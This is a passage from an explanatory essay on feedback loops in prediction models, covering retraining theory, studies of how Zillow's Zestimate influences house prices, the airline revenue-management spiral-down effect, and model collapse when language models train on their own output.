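For a group of identical houses that all get the same estimate, the slope of the squared error changes by 2 for every dollar of change in the estimate or the price, so β and γ are both 2. Raising the estimate by a dollar raises sale prices by α dollars, so ε is the reliance α. The condition becomes α < 1, and the error is multiplied by α each round, as the price rule implies. At a reliance of 0.9, the theorem guarantees that an error of $50,000 falls below $1,000 within 40 rounds, and the exact number is 38.

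If reliance stays fixed below 1 and tastes don't change, the stable estimate is the true value. It is also optimal, because any error in the estimate adds to the measured loss. The coin example is different because the forecast changes how predictable the outcome is, whereas a price estimate at fixed reliance only changes the average outcome.

With a finite sample of sales, the theorem guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the stable model, and only if ε is below γ/(2β), which here means a reliance below one half. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since errors under the price rule stay bounded at any reliance below 1.

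Above the threshold, retraining can fail to settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, like a traffic jam that forms only when it is forecast to be unlikely. Retraining then alternates forever between forecasts of 1 and 0. The optimal forecast is one half, which is wrong by one half every time because it prevents the jam.

In housing, the same model can cause different data depending on when the company deploys it, because tastes and reliance on the model change. This also violates an assumption of the theorem. A market can therefore easily meet the convergence condition at first and later move towards the full reliance that Malik and Manzoor describe.

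### A perfect score with no information

At full reliance, the sensitivity equals γ/β and the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose a model values every home in a city at $300,000. If everyone accepts the estimates, every home sells for $300,000. Retraining on those sales returns the same model, and its measured error is zero. The model is therefore both stable and optimal, because no loss can be lower than zero, and the same would be true of a model that valued every home at $3 million.

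Performative risk is another name for the stated error. The stated error is misleading well before reliance reaches 100%, so the problem doesn't depend on the unrealistic case of someone selling a mansion for $300,000. Choosing the model with the lowest performative risk therefore can't solve it.

An accurate estimate does no damage in the pricing loop, since it pulls prices towards the right number, but other loops can spoil a model that starts out accurate. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommendation system whose positive decisions raise the probability of a click by 20% and whose negative decisions lower it by 20%. The first model predicts people's real interests without bias. Later models are retrained on the clicks, and after about 10,000 steps their errors settle at roughly +0.2 for one group of users and −0.2 for the other. The final model predicts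 clicks well, though clicks no longer match interests. The error doesn't fade because each decision changes the click probability by the same amount whether or not the first prediction was right.

### Can a weak signal survive strong feedback?

Moritz Hardt, one of the authors of *Performative Prediction*, has since argued that retraining is more robust than the original theorem suggests. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that part of every outcome has nothing to do with the model. With reliance again written as α, the setting is

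average outcome = w × stable signal + α × prediction

where w is the weight of the signal. On a video site, for example, the signal might be a video's quality. The prediction matters too, because the site gives more prominence to videos with a high predicted watch time, and so people watch them for longer.

The weights don't have to add up to 1. If α is 1 or more and w is above zero, plain retraining never settles, and positive predictions grow without limit. Hardt's remedy is regularization, a penalty on large predictions that developers normally use to stop a model from memorising noise. With a penalty of strength λ, retraining gives

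next prediction = (w × signal + α × prediction)/(1 + λ)

This converges if and only if the absolute value of α is below 1 + λ, so a strong enough penalty makes it converge however strong the feedback is. The predictions then settle at w/(1 + λ − α) times the signal.

This remedy gives predictions on the wrong scale. Suppose w is 0.1, α is 1.5 and λ is 1, and two videos have quality scores of 10 and 20. The predicted watch times settle at 2 and 4 minutes, while people actually watch for 4 and 8. The better video ranks first, but each prediction is half the actual watch time. Hardt accepts this and concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of the alternatives but not their absolute values.

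Hardt also proves that a site does not need the penalty if it rescales all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. The predictions then converge on the signal's ranking however strong the feedback is, unless the first predictions are the exact reverse of the signal. The remaining misalignment, measured by the tangent of half the angle between predictions and signal, shrinks by a factor of at least α/(w + α) each round, so convergence is slow when the signal is weak.

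A home seller needs a price, not just the kind of ranking that is enough to order a page of videos. In housing, w is 1 − α, and plain retraining already converges on the true value when reliance is below 1. Adding a penalty would make the estimates less accurate. If reliance is 90% and developers apply a penalty of 0.1 to each home's difference from the city average, a home worth $100,000 more than average would end up with an estimate only $50,000 above average.

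Even the ranking can be wrong if people rely on the estimates more for some homes than for others. With the same penalty and a reliance of 50%, a home worth $80,000 more than average gets an estimate about $67,000 above average. The model then ranks it above the more valuable home. Hardt's analysis allows for this because each prediction has its own scale when feedback is uneven.

Hardt's most useful result for prices may be a way to measure reliance, α, from the estimates themselves. If nothing else changes, each change in the estimate is α times the previous one. In the earlier example of the $500,000 house, successive estimates were $550,000, $525,000 and $512,500. The second fall is half the first, so α is 0.5, and the true value is ($525,000 − 0.5 × $550,000)/0.5, or $500,000. But if tastes add $5,000 to the house's value after the first round, the third estimate is $515,000. The same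 calculation gives a reliance of 0.4 and a value of about $508,000, when the correct figures are 0.5 and $505,000. Hardt notes that the method fails when the signal changes over time, which it always does in housing.

All these theorems require w to be above zero. If the price has stopped responding to value, w is zero and retraining has no signal to learn from. Plain retraining then returns the same estimates, rescaling preserves the model's initial ranking, and a penalty shrinks every estimate towards zero, or towards the city average if developers penalise deviations from that. But w doesn't need to be large. Even at a reliance of 99%, the remaining 1% of people's own judgement eventually corrects an old error, though slowly. The true value also keeps changing. Hardt shows that the influence of the first estimates still dies out in that case, but later estimates may never settle.

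Hardt's result also applies to each kind of home separately. Estimates could stop changing in a neighbourhood where everyone follows them but continue to track value in the one next to it.

### Simulations of a hidden loop

Khritankov tested the loop on a standard dataset of Boston house prices, using a linear model and a more flexible one built from decision trees. The simulation trains each model on part of the first 30% of the homes and then sells the rest one at a time. With probability p, the buyer follows the model's estimate and pays a price that varies randomly around it. Otherwise the home sells for its original price. Each new sale replaces the oldest one in the data, and in the main runs the models retrain after every 20 sales.

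A second parameter, s, sets how widely the prices scatter around the estimate, as a multiple of the model's squared error in its latest test. A small s means people follow the estimate closely. Because the scatter depends on the measured error, people also follow the estimate more closely as the model appears to improve, which roughly represents the feedback between stated error and reliance.

Khritankov scored the models on held-out sales by R², the share of the variation in prices that a model explains. The scores rose towards a perfect 1.0 over the rounds, and they rose faster when more people followed the estimates. The linear model began with the lower score but overtook the tree model after several rounds. When p was 0.75, the linear model's score came close to 1.0 as long as s was below 1.25, while the tree model's did so only when s was below 0.5. When p was below 0.5, the score sometimes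 fell because buyers' random deviations added noise to the data. Retraining after nearly every sale made the tree model's score erratic and kept it from reaching 1.0.

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose the estimates themselves stay the same and all the data turn over each round. A share p of the new prices then misses the estimates by s times the old squared error, and the rest miss by the original amount:

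next squared error = p × s × present squared error + (1 − p) × original squared error

When p × s is below 1, the measured error settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p × s) times its original level. With p at 0.75 and s at 0.3, it falls by about two-thirds, even though the estimates haven't changed.

The arithmetic doesn't explain why the linear model scored near-perfectly with s above 1, where the error should grow. The runs may have been too short for that growth to appear. The Boston dataset has only 506 homes, so each test used about 38 sales, and the runs replaced the data little more than twice.

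Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, ask what happens if such a process runs forever. They follow the distribution of the gaps between estimates and recorded prices. If f_t is its density after t steps, their main theorem supposes that

f_t(x) ≤ ψ_t × |g(ψ_t × x)|

for some fixed function g with a finite total area, and some sequence of numbers ψ_t. The larger ψ_t is, the narrower the distribution must be. If ψ_t grows without limit, the gaps all shrink to zero. If ψ_t falls to zero, the gaps spread out so widely that any fixed range contains almost none of them. When each distribution is an exactly rescaled copy of the first and ψ_t approaches a positive constant, the distribution settles at a fixed width.

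In the paper's example, ψ_t equals t, and the standard deviation of the gaps falls from 5 to 0.05 after 100 steps. Veprikov and colleagues also prove that the variance of the gaps falls at least as fast as 1/ψ_t². The variance is easier to check in data than the full distribution. This result supports Khritankov's 2021 conjecture that a self-reinforcing loop exists when each step brings the system's possible performance scores closer together.

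The theorem describes what happens for a given sequence ψ_t, but it doesn't say which sequence a particular market will produce. To find out for one process, Veprikov and colleagues ran simulations with 2,000 invented items and ten features each, repeating each run ten times. They used the same two parameters as Khritankov:

| Share who follow (p) | Scatter (s) | Gap between estimate and price |
|---|---|---|
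| 1 | 0 | Shrinks towards zero |
| 1 | 3 | Spreads without limit |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Stays almost the same |

The arithmetic above gives the same answers. In the first case the error vanishes, in the second it triples with each turnover of the data, and in the third it settles only about 1% below its original level. Most of the other combinations they tried moved clearly towards one extreme or the other.

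If the process follows the same rule at every step, ψ_t must be a power such as 1.01^t, so a short record would be enough to predict the long run. Some simulations followed this pattern, but a housing market probably wouldn't, because people change how much they rely on the predictions as they see the results. The experiments used only linear models and two artificial datasets. The gap that shrinks in the first case is the stated error, not the true one.

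### How airlines made their best customers disappear

Airline pricing has an older version of the problem, which some practitioners knew about before machine-learning researchers took it up. An airline sells cheap tickets first but holds back some seats for travellers who will pay more. If it holds back too few, it turns those travellers away or sells them cheap tickets, and if it holds back too many, it flies with empty seats. The usual method, Littlewood's rule, sets the number so that high-fare demand stays within the held seats with probability

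1 − low fare/high fare

With fares of 400 and 100, this is 75%. The last seat held back has a 25% chance of selling for 400, so it earns 100 on average, the same as a sure sale at 100.

The rule assumes that high-fare demand doesn't depend on how many cheap seats are for sale. But many travellers who would pay 400 will buy a ticket for 100 if one is available. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses what happens when an airline ignores this and keeps updating its forecasts from sales. When these travellers buy cheap tickets, the sales data show less high-fare demand, so the airline reserves fewer seats for high fares on later flights and sells more cheap tickets.

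Eijken (2009), in *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, gives a small example. A plane has 60 seats, and 50 people want to fly. All of them would pay 400, but they will buy at 100 if they can. The airline starts with the best policy, holding all 60 seats for the high fare. It sells 50 and concludes that high-fare demand is 50. On the second flight, it holds 50 seats for the high fare and offers the other ten at 100. The first ten customers buy those, so the airline observes a high-fare demand of only 40.

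| Flight | Seats held | High-fare sales | Low-fare sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

Each stage ends at a flight number four times that of the stage before. The airline uses its whole sales history, so the lower figure has to make up three-quarters of that history before the rule responds. Even so, revenue on a daily route would fall by 75% within nine months. From flight 1,025 onwards, the airline holds no seats for high-fare passengers. It forecasts no high-fare demand and sees none, although all 50 passengers would still pay 400.

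Missing data can't explain this, since the airline in the example records every customer who arrives. It doesn't require a bad starting policy either. In an earlier conference abstract with the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulated a plane with 100 seats and fares of 1 and 0.7. The best number of seats to hold was 95, while the manager's mistaken model gave 70, which would have been a tolerable error if the manager had kept to it. But updating the model from sales drove the number down to the worst possible value, even when the airline began by holding all 100 seats.

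Lecture slides from MIT describe the same cycle and show revenue falling by 45% when an airline drops all its ticket restrictions but keeps its traditional forecasting method. Some of that loss would occur with any forecasting method, because restrictions such as a required Saturday-night stay keep business travellers from buying cheap tickets. Eijken also tested a version of the seat rule that allows for customers who switch fares, and found that it reduced the spiral but didn't eliminate it.

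### Errors that drift and errors that wander

In Eijken's example, as long as some high-fare tickets sell and the airline holds no more seats than the plane has, the observed demand follows a simple rule:

high-fare demand observed = seats held + customers − seats on the plane

The observation moves seat for seat with the airline's own decision, much as sale prices move dollar for dollar with the estimate at full reliance. The two cases differ in what is added to the decision or the estimate. With 50 customers and 60 seats, the airline's figure is always ten too low to keep the policy unchanged, so the number of held seats keeps falling. That number would stay the same with exactly 60 customers and rise with 70.

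In the housing model, the change in the error each round is as likely to be positive as negative. At full reliance, most of these changes cancel, so the error after 100 rounds is typically ten times the change in a single round. If the changes were all the same size and in the same direction, the error would be a hundred times that change. Housing errors also cancel across the market, but airline errors don't cancel across flights, because sales data shift the errors in the same direction on every route with flexible customers and spare seats.

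Eijken describes a case of the airline model, from Cooper and colleagues, in which observed demand is normally distributed around the number of seats held. If the low fare is more than half the high fare, the number of held seats spirals down, and if it is less than half, the number spirals up. If it is exactly half, the average change is zero and the number settles at a random level. In that case, if the airline starts by holding 60 seats and observed demand typically varies by ten, the final number is typically about 13 seats above or below 60. It depends on the starting point and luck rather than on what customers would pay.

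An airline in a downward spiral can see its revenue fall, even if it blames the market, but a housing site can't detect a similar problem from average prices.

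## What housing data show

A correlation between estimates and sale prices can't show how much people rely on the estimates. Renovating a house, for example, may raise both its estimate and its price even if nobody involved has looked at Zillow. Researchers need cases where the estimate changes but the house doesn't, which happens whenever Zillow updates its algorithm. Studies by Malik and Manzoor and by Fu and colleagues used these updates. Both teams recorded Zillow's pages for homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh about every two weeks from early 2019.

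### Matched homes with opposite errors

When Zillow updates its algorithm, it may recalculate past estimates. A home then has two estimates for the day it was listed, the one displayed at the time and the one from the new algorithm. Malik and Manzoor treat the gap between them as the displayed estimate's error. They matched homes whose displayed estimate was more than 1% above the new one with similar homes whose displayed estimate was more than 1% below it. On average, the displayed estimates were 7.1% too high in the first group and 7.1% too low in the second.

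The overestimated homes sold for 2.22% more. Dividing this by the 14.2-point difference in the estimates gives a reliance of about 15%. Because there were only 2,414 sales, the true figure could be from about 7% to 24%.

Malik and Manzoor also estimate that reliance ranges from 10% to 50% across the market and is highest for the cheapest homes. They derived both ends of this range from a fitted line relating the price gap to the logarithm of a home's value, rather than measuring each end separately. The line gives a gap of 7.5% for a $50,000 home and 1.4% for a $500,000 home. It reaches zero at about $830,000 and is negative above that, so the ends of the range are only a loose guide.

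A more serious problem is that the new estimate also has errors. Suppose the best prediction of a home's price gives 85% of the weight to the new estimate and 15% to the old one, because the old algorithm captured something the new one misses. The matched homes would then show almost the same price gap even if no buyer or seller had seen an estimate. Matching on home features reduces this risk but can't remove it, so 15% may overstate how much the estimates influence prices.

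In the same data, sellers listed homes in the overestimated group at prices 1.4% higher, a response of about 10%. At a given list price, buyers paid 1.2% more for these homes, a response of about 8%, and the homes sold roughly four days sooner.

### Three updates in 2019

Fu and colleagues use Zillow's algorithm updates of April, June and October 2019 as instrumental variables, meaning sources of change in the estimate that should affect prices only through the estimate. Each update changed how the algorithm converts a home's features into dollars. If an update adds $5,000 to the value of a second bathroom, and owners of two-bathroom homes then raise their asking prices more than other owners do, the estimate is the likely cause, because people's preference for a second bathroom is unlikely to change in the same week as the algorithm.

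Across 17,364 listings, a 1% higher estimate before listing raised the list price by 0.733%. The effect was 0.579% in listings within about a month of an update, where the assumption about tastes is safest. That drop suggests the full-year figure includes some real changes in what buyers wanted. The method also uses dozens of home features as instruments, and using that many tends to pull the result towards the ordinary correlation, which was 0.639 here. In the first version of the paper by Fu and colleagues, a different instrument, based on distant comparable homes that Zillow rarely showed to the seller, gave 0.66.

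The evidence on sale prices is thinner. Texas doesn't require owners to disclose them, so the analysis covers only 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh. At a given list price, a 1% higher estimate after listing raised the sale price by 0.081%, with a standard error of 0.039. Without the June update, the effect was 0.054% and no longer statistically significant. The estimate in the first version was 0.26%.

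The two papers' estimates for buyers are therefore both about 8% once the list price is fixed, but their estimates for sellers differ by a factor of seven.

### From sale prices back to estimates

To study the other half of the loop, Malik and Manzoor examined 1,346 homes in three Pittsburgh-area zip codes. Zillow's page for each home shows four or five comparable sales. These are nearly always houses that sold in the past year, lie within two kilometres of the home, and have between half and double its floor area. These limits create a natural experiment. When a house sells just under two kilometres from one home and just over two kilometres from the home next door, only the first home gets a new comparable sale.

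Malik and Manzoor matched homes whose comparable sales had changed with similar homes whose comparable sales had not:

| Average rise in comparable sale prices | Rise in the Zestimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.83 |
| 6.7% | 4.4% | 0.66 |
| 11.5% | 8.6% | 0.75 |

A 1% rise in comparable sale prices raises a home's Zestimate by 0.66% to 0.83%. The average price of the displayed sales also explains about 96% of the variation in Zestimates between these homes. But the displayed sales are only a sample of those the algorithm uses, and a new sale on the page may coincide with others that aren't displayed. The ratio therefore shows how closely the estimate follows local prices, but doesn't isolate the weight of any one sale.

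### Fifteen per cent or seventy-three?

The 15% and 0.733 figures differ partly because the first describes sale prices and the second list prices. But Malik and Manzoor also report a figure for list prices, 10%, which is directly comparable with 0.733, and the papers cover the same cities in the same year. The difference must therefore come largely from their methods.

Zillow's recalculated estimates may already have contained some information from the list price, in which case controlling for them would hide much of the sellers' response. But list prices in the matched sample still scatter by about 12% around the recalculated estimates, which suggests that little of this happened. No study has settled the disagreement.

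The loop gain is the fraction of an error left after a full round. It depends on how much of the sellers' response carries through to the sale price. In Fu and colleagues' regression, a 1% higher list price goes with a 0.939% higher sale price. If the estimate stays 1% too high after listing, the sale price rises by about 0.77% in total, which is the sellers' response of 0.733 multiplied by 0.939, plus the direct effect of 0.081.

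This total is almost certainly too high. The 0.939 isn't a causal estimate, because owners of better houses both ask for and receive more. A list price that is high only because of a bad estimate should raise the sale price by less. A response of 0.77 would also mean that the published error is only 23% of the true error, so the published median of about 7% for unlisted homes would correspond to a true error of around 30%. Zillow's measured error was only about 14% in 2006, when the Zestimate was new and few people can have relied on it. The research model in *GenZ* (2025), whose predictions no buyer was following, has a median error of about 12% without using list prices.

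A more realistic figure comes from Northcraft and Neale's experiment, in which estate agents' valuations of the same house moved by 41% of the change in list price. Using 0.41 in place of 0.939 gives a total response of about 0.38. The table multiplies each response by the ratio of 0.66 to 0.83 from the previous section.

| Basis | Sale-price response | Loop gain | Half-life in rounds | Added long-run variance |
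|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and Manzoor | 0.16 | 0.10–0.13 | 0.3 | 1–2% |
| Fu and colleagues, 41% of list-price change survives | 0.38 | 0.25–0.32 | 0.5–0.6 | 7–11% |
| Fu and colleagues, 94% survives | 0.77 | 0.51–0.64 | 1.0–1.5 | 35–69% |

The last column assumes the less favourable case, in which similar homes share their errors. All three gains are well below 1, so a single error fades within a few rounds. But how much errors build up depends a good deal on which row is right.

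### A missing link in the simulation

Fu and colleagues put their measured effects into the simulation described earlier, where estimates that start 20% too high on average return to normal after about sixty weeks. In their appendix, a simulated sale price equals the baseline price plus 0.081 times the error in the current estimate. The formula doesn't include the list price, so a higher list price never directly raises the simulated sale price.

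If a home has a baseline price of 100 and an estimate of 120, the owner lists it for about 15 more than usual. The simulated algorithm then adds 0.565 times that increase to the existing estimate, raising it to about 128. But the home sells for only 2.3 above its baseline. With the 0.939 link included, it would sell for about 16 above.

The error still keeps circulating, because list prices also go directly into the estimates of comparable homes. How much the missing link shortens the recovery depends on the mix of list and sale prices averaged in those estimates, which the paper does not specify. If the two count equally, a rough calculation from the simulation's rules gives a loop gain of 0.42 without the link and 0.77 with it, for half-lives of 0.8 and 2.6 rounds. If the average includes every home still on the market, there are about eighteen list prices for each sale, and the link raises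 the gain only from 0.70 to 0.74.

The simulated errors would fade in either case, so the main conclusion holds. The sixty-week figure is less certain, and the simulated effect on sale prices is much too small if list prices affect them at all.

### The pandemic as a test

To check the simulation against real prices, Fu and colleagues used a shock that affected some places more than others, the US declaration of a national emergency over Covid-19 on 13 March 2020. Homes listed in the four weeks before the declaration already had list prices, so an unusual ratio of sale price to list price showed how local buyers had reacted. After adjusting for the homes, the zip code and its usual ratio in 2019, they sorted zip codes by whether the ratio was higher or lower than expected. They then compared homes listed later in the two groups, because a strong feedback loop should make the difference between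 the groups persist.

| Listed in 2020 | Gap in Zestimate before listing | Gap in list price | Gap in sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April | 5.6% | 1.6% | −1.5% |
| May–June | 4.8% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| July–August | 4.5% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| September–October | 2.1% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| November–December | 4.0% | 2.3% | −2.7% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the disturbance faded within months. The sale prices support this conclusion. Allowing for sampling error, the gap at the end of the year was between about −8% and 3%, which excludes the 4.7% of early summer. The list prices are less clear, because their final gap could be anywhere from −3% to 8% and so may not have shrunk at all. The Zestimate gap was still 4.0% in the last period. The list-price gap between the same groups was already 3.5% in July and August 2019, long before the pandemic, though that could be chance.

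Silaghi and colleagues correctly object that the pandemic was an event outside the loop, but an unusual sale price enters the training data in the same way whatever caused it. Imprecision is the bigger limitation. The test provides evidence against a loop that preserves nearly all of an error for months, but it can't distinguish a gain of 0.1 from one of 0.6.

In their first version, Fu and colleagues compared neighbourhoods instead of zip codes and found no later price gap, though homes in neighbourhoods with a negative surprise took over a third longer to find a buyer. Because it found no price gap, that version couldn't show whether such a gap fades over time.

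### Errors can fade while accuracy stays overstated

Based on their results, Fu and colleagues dismiss the concern about persistent errors. Malik and Manzoor would agree about any single error, since they write that an error in one home's price slowly shrinks because sellers also have other information. But they worry about the published accuracy of the whole model, which neither the simulation nor the pandemic test examines.

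Suppose reliance is 15%, meaning each sale price moves 15% of the way towards Zillow's estimate, and the estimate moves by three-quarters of any change in comparable prices. A $20,000 overestimate adds $3,000 to sale prices and $2,250 to the next estimates, and after another round only about $250 is left. But new errors keep arriving, and Zillow measures each one against a sale price that the estimate has already influenced, so the measured error is too small in every round.

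At this level of reliance the effect is modest and may not make the model over-confident. If we treat the published median of 7% as a typical error, and sellers' own valuations are typically off by 5.3%, the stated-error formula gives a true error of about 7.9%. If sellers are off by 16%, disagreement between people adds so much noise to sale prices that the true error is only about 5%, and the Zestimate is more accurate than the published figure suggests. The true and published errors are equal when sellers are off by about 10.6%.

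### Why reliance is so far below 100%

The equilibrium theory fits the data worse. It predicts full reliance when R, the ratio of the model's error variance before release to people's own, is below 4. Correcting for 15% reliance raises the Zestimate's error from the published 7% to about 8.2%. Homeowners' errors in Malik and Manzoor's surveys, from 1986 to 1999, ranged from 5.3% to 16%, which puts R between about 0.3 and 2.4. The theory therefore implies that every sale price should be moving towards the Zestimate, but the measured reliance is 15%, or perhaps 38%.

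Low adoption, Malik and Manzoor's own explanation, can fully explain the shortfall only if no more than about 20% to 40% of people follow the weighting rule. According to FOX Business' *Penn professor says Zillow 'systematically deceives consumers' about agent connections*, Zillow's 2025 survey found that roughly 68% of buyers use Zillow in their search. If all of them followed the rule, reliance would settle between 32% and 66%. But browsing listings isn't the same as trusting the estimate, and the survey came six years after the price data. Low adoption can explain only part of the shortfall.

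Slow convergence is harder to defend, because the Zestimate had been public for 13 years by 2019 and, with an R of 2.4, the rule takes reliance to 29% as soon as people see the first published error. The model's earlier errors could still matter. If the error was 14% in 2006 and owners were off by 5.3%, R was about 7, and reliance would have settled at 17%. As the model improved, R would have dropped below 4 and reliance should have started to climb. It would have stayed near 15% only if people took years to notice the improvement.

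Sellers may also know more than the surveys imply, since most surveyed homeowners aren't about to sell and haven't looked at recent sales. A typical error of about 3% among sellers would explain a reliance of 15% and put R at nearly 8, well above the threshold. This is the simplest way to reconcile the theory with the data, but nobody has measured sellers' errors when they list their homes.

Alternatively, the weighting rule may be wrong about how people respond to a stated error. It predicts less reliance on an estimate when the stated error is larger, but in the first version of their paper, Fu and colleagues found the opposite. The effect on list prices was 0.577 where Zillow's displayed range was narrow and 0.022 higher where it was wide. The rule could still hold if homes with wide ranges are also hard for their owners to value, which should raise reliance. Consistent with this, the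 effect was 0.095 higher in Austin, where sale prices are not public, and 0.070 higher in neighbourhoods with very varied homes. Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, studied 120,482 sales in the Boston area and, by Fu and colleagues' summary, found more reliance where other information was harder to process.

Sellers respond only slightly to visible mistakes in nearby Zestimates. The Zestimate's effect on list prices was 0.67 for the tenth of listings with the most accurate nearby estimates and 0.65 for the tenth with the least accurate. If people respond this weakly to accuracy, a shrinking stated error can't increase their reliance much.

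The theory also treats buyers and sellers as equally reliant on the estimate. Fu and colleagues' figures for sellers, 0.58 to 0.73, fall within the 36% to 84% that the rule predicts from a published error of 7%, but buyers barely respond to the estimate once they know the list price. Buyers have usually visited the house, and a sale needs their agreement. The most likely explanations for the shortfall seem to be that sellers are better informed and that the rule exaggerates the response to stated accuracy. Buyers' independence also seems to keep the loop weak, even where sellers follow the estimate closely.

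All of these measurements predate Zillow's neural network of 2021 and the arrival of chatbots that quote house prices. Reliance may have changed since.

### Do overestimates have more influence?

The first version of Fu and colleagues' paper suggests that people don't follow high and low estimates equally, although the calculations so far assume they do. Sellers responded most when the Zestimate was within 20% of what nearby comparable homes implied, less when it was above that range, and least when it was below it. Buyers also responded less to an estimate well below the list price.

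This is to be expected, since sellers have little reason to accept a low figure. Overestimates may therefore raise prices more easily than underestimates lower them. A newly listed home can serve as a comparable for as many as 150 others, so the imbalance could spread. The pandemic test found no sign of runaway prices in places with a positive surprise, but because it compared places, it would miss an upward drift common to all of them.

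### Who gains from the Zestimate

A pricing model can distort prices and still leave people better off. The 2025 *Marketing Science* study mentioned earlier, *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, estimates the benefit. Runshan Fu, who also co-wrote the feedback study, and four other researchers modeled how buyers and sellers behave, fitted the model to Pittsburgh data and compared outcomes with and without the Zestimate. The sample was 4,027 homes listed between February and October 2019, according to NYU Stern's *Zillow's Zestimate*.

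On average, the Zestimate raised seller profit by 4.36% and buyer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by 5.94%. Both sides can gain because sellers who are less unsure of their home's value can afford to wait for a buyer who really wants it. INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025) breaks the results down by neighbourhood:

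| | Poorer neighbourhoods | Richer neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Seller profit | +4.78% | +4.21% |
| Buyer surplus | +9.09% | +7.26% |

(Both buyer figures are above the overall average of 5.94%, so the averages must use different weights or different sets of homes.) Poorer neighbourhoods gained more, even though their Zestimates were less accurate, because people there had been less certain of home values to begin with. But only 44% of the homes that Zillow undervalued brought their sellers a higher profit.

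The study's abstract treats the Zestimate as a signal of a given accuracy and doesn't mention feedback. Its comparison therefore covers how an estimate affects the people who see it, but not how their sale prices affect later estimates. The omission probably matters little at a reliance of 15%, but it could matter more in poor neighbourhoods, since reliance is about 50% for the cheapest homes on Malik and Manzoor's fitted line. Evaluating the estimates against sale prices would also overstate their accuracy, especially where people follow them most closely.

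The price a home would sell for without an algorithm is not necessarily the right one. Raymond (2024), in *The Market Effects of Algorithms*, studied counties in four southern US states that digitised their housing records between 2009 and 2021, which let investors value homes by algorithm. Before digitisation, minority owners received about 5% less than white owners for similar homes. The algorithmic investors paid both groups the same. The gap then also narrowed, from 5% to 3%, in sales to ordinary households, partly because sale prices influence later list prices.

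Zestimate errors spread in the same way, but here a correction seems to have spread instead. Raymond checked whether the investors had overpaid and found that they earned similar returns when they resold minority-owned and white-owned homes. Resale prices are weak evidence on their own, because the investors had helped to raise them. Ordinary households, who could inspect the homes, also paid more, which is better evidence that the old prices were too low.

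### The closure of Zillow Offers

Zillow's home-buying business, Zillow Offers, is the best-known failure involving the company's pricing models, but it isn't clear evidence of a feedback loop. *Price Prediction Turns Perilous* reports that Zillow closed the business in 2021 because its algorithm couldn't forecast prices accurately enough. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Zillow announced write-downs of $569 million, about $30,000 for each home it held. The company had also begun to bid more for standard homes than its model predicted they were worth, in order to compete with ordinary sales.

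Neither explanation involves feedback. Arbuzov and colleagues add badly timed market changes, operational mistakes and limits on capital as possible causes. If anything, the losses suggest that buyers did not rely very heavily on Zillow's estimates. If buyers had accepted the estimates in full, the company could have resold its homes at those prices. At a reliance of 15%, an estimate that is $30,000 too high adds only about $4,500 to the resale price.

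## Models trained directly on their own answers

In housing, buyers' own judgement keeps the loop weak, but there is no similar check when developers train a language model on its own answers. The model answers a question, the answer becomes the label, and the next version learns from it. Developers do this on purpose when they have no correct answers to train on, and by accident when the text they collect from the web includes model output.

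### Two answers and a hundred samples

Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Its developers draw 100 answers and refit the model so that its probability of A, p, equals the share of As among them. Then they repeat the process with the new model.

The sample contains 60 As on average, so p doesn't move on average. But a particular sample might contain 55 or 66, and the next sample then varies around that number instead of 60. Nothing pulls p back, so it wanders until a sample happens to contain only one of the answers, and after that the model can never give the other.

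Since the average stays at 0.6 and every run ends at 0 or 1, the model ends up certain of A 60% of the time and certain of B 40% of the time. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, use this process as their simplest example. A handy measure of the model's remaining uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is zero when the model is certain. With n samples per round, its expected value after k rounds is

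p × (1 − p) × (1 − 1/n)^k

When n is 100 samples per round, the uncertainty halves about every 69 rounds, and the model takes roughly 135 rounds on average to become certain. With 1,000 samples per round, both take ten times as long.

Suppose there are many such questions, A is the right answer to all of them, and each probability drifts independently. 60% of the model's answers are right at both the start and the end, but by the end it gives every answer with complete confidence. The model's most probable answer was right on every question at the start, but is wrong on 40% of them at the end.

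Geneticists call this process drift. In a small population with no natural selection, one variant of a gene eventually replaces the others by chance. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) applies this genetic model to self-training.

### Model collapse and the original data

Machine-learning researchers call this loss of variety model collapse. The name comes from work by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues in 2023 and 2024, which showed that rare items disappear over repeated rounds when each model learns only from the previous model's output. Under Suresh and colleagues' formula, a word that occurs once in the original data has about a 2% chance of surviving 100 rounds, while a word that occurs 100 times has about an 86% chance.

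These results assume that developers throw away the old data every round, which few would do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse doesn't occur if developers keep the real data and add the model's output to it. In the two-answer example, this is because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total and moves p less if the developers keep the original 100 answers and add 100 new ones each round. The expected uncertainty then falls by only about 0.6%, however many rounds they run, and p typically ends about four percentage points from 60%.

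Adding fresh outside data also helps. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) proves that a model trained only on its own samples always collapses to a single random answer, but that any steady share of outside data prevents this. With a tiny share, though, the model can still come close to collapse. In the two-answer example, if 10 of every 100 samples come from the original source, p typically strays 11 points from 60%. If only one does, p typically strays 28 points, so the model is often nearly certain of one answer or the other.

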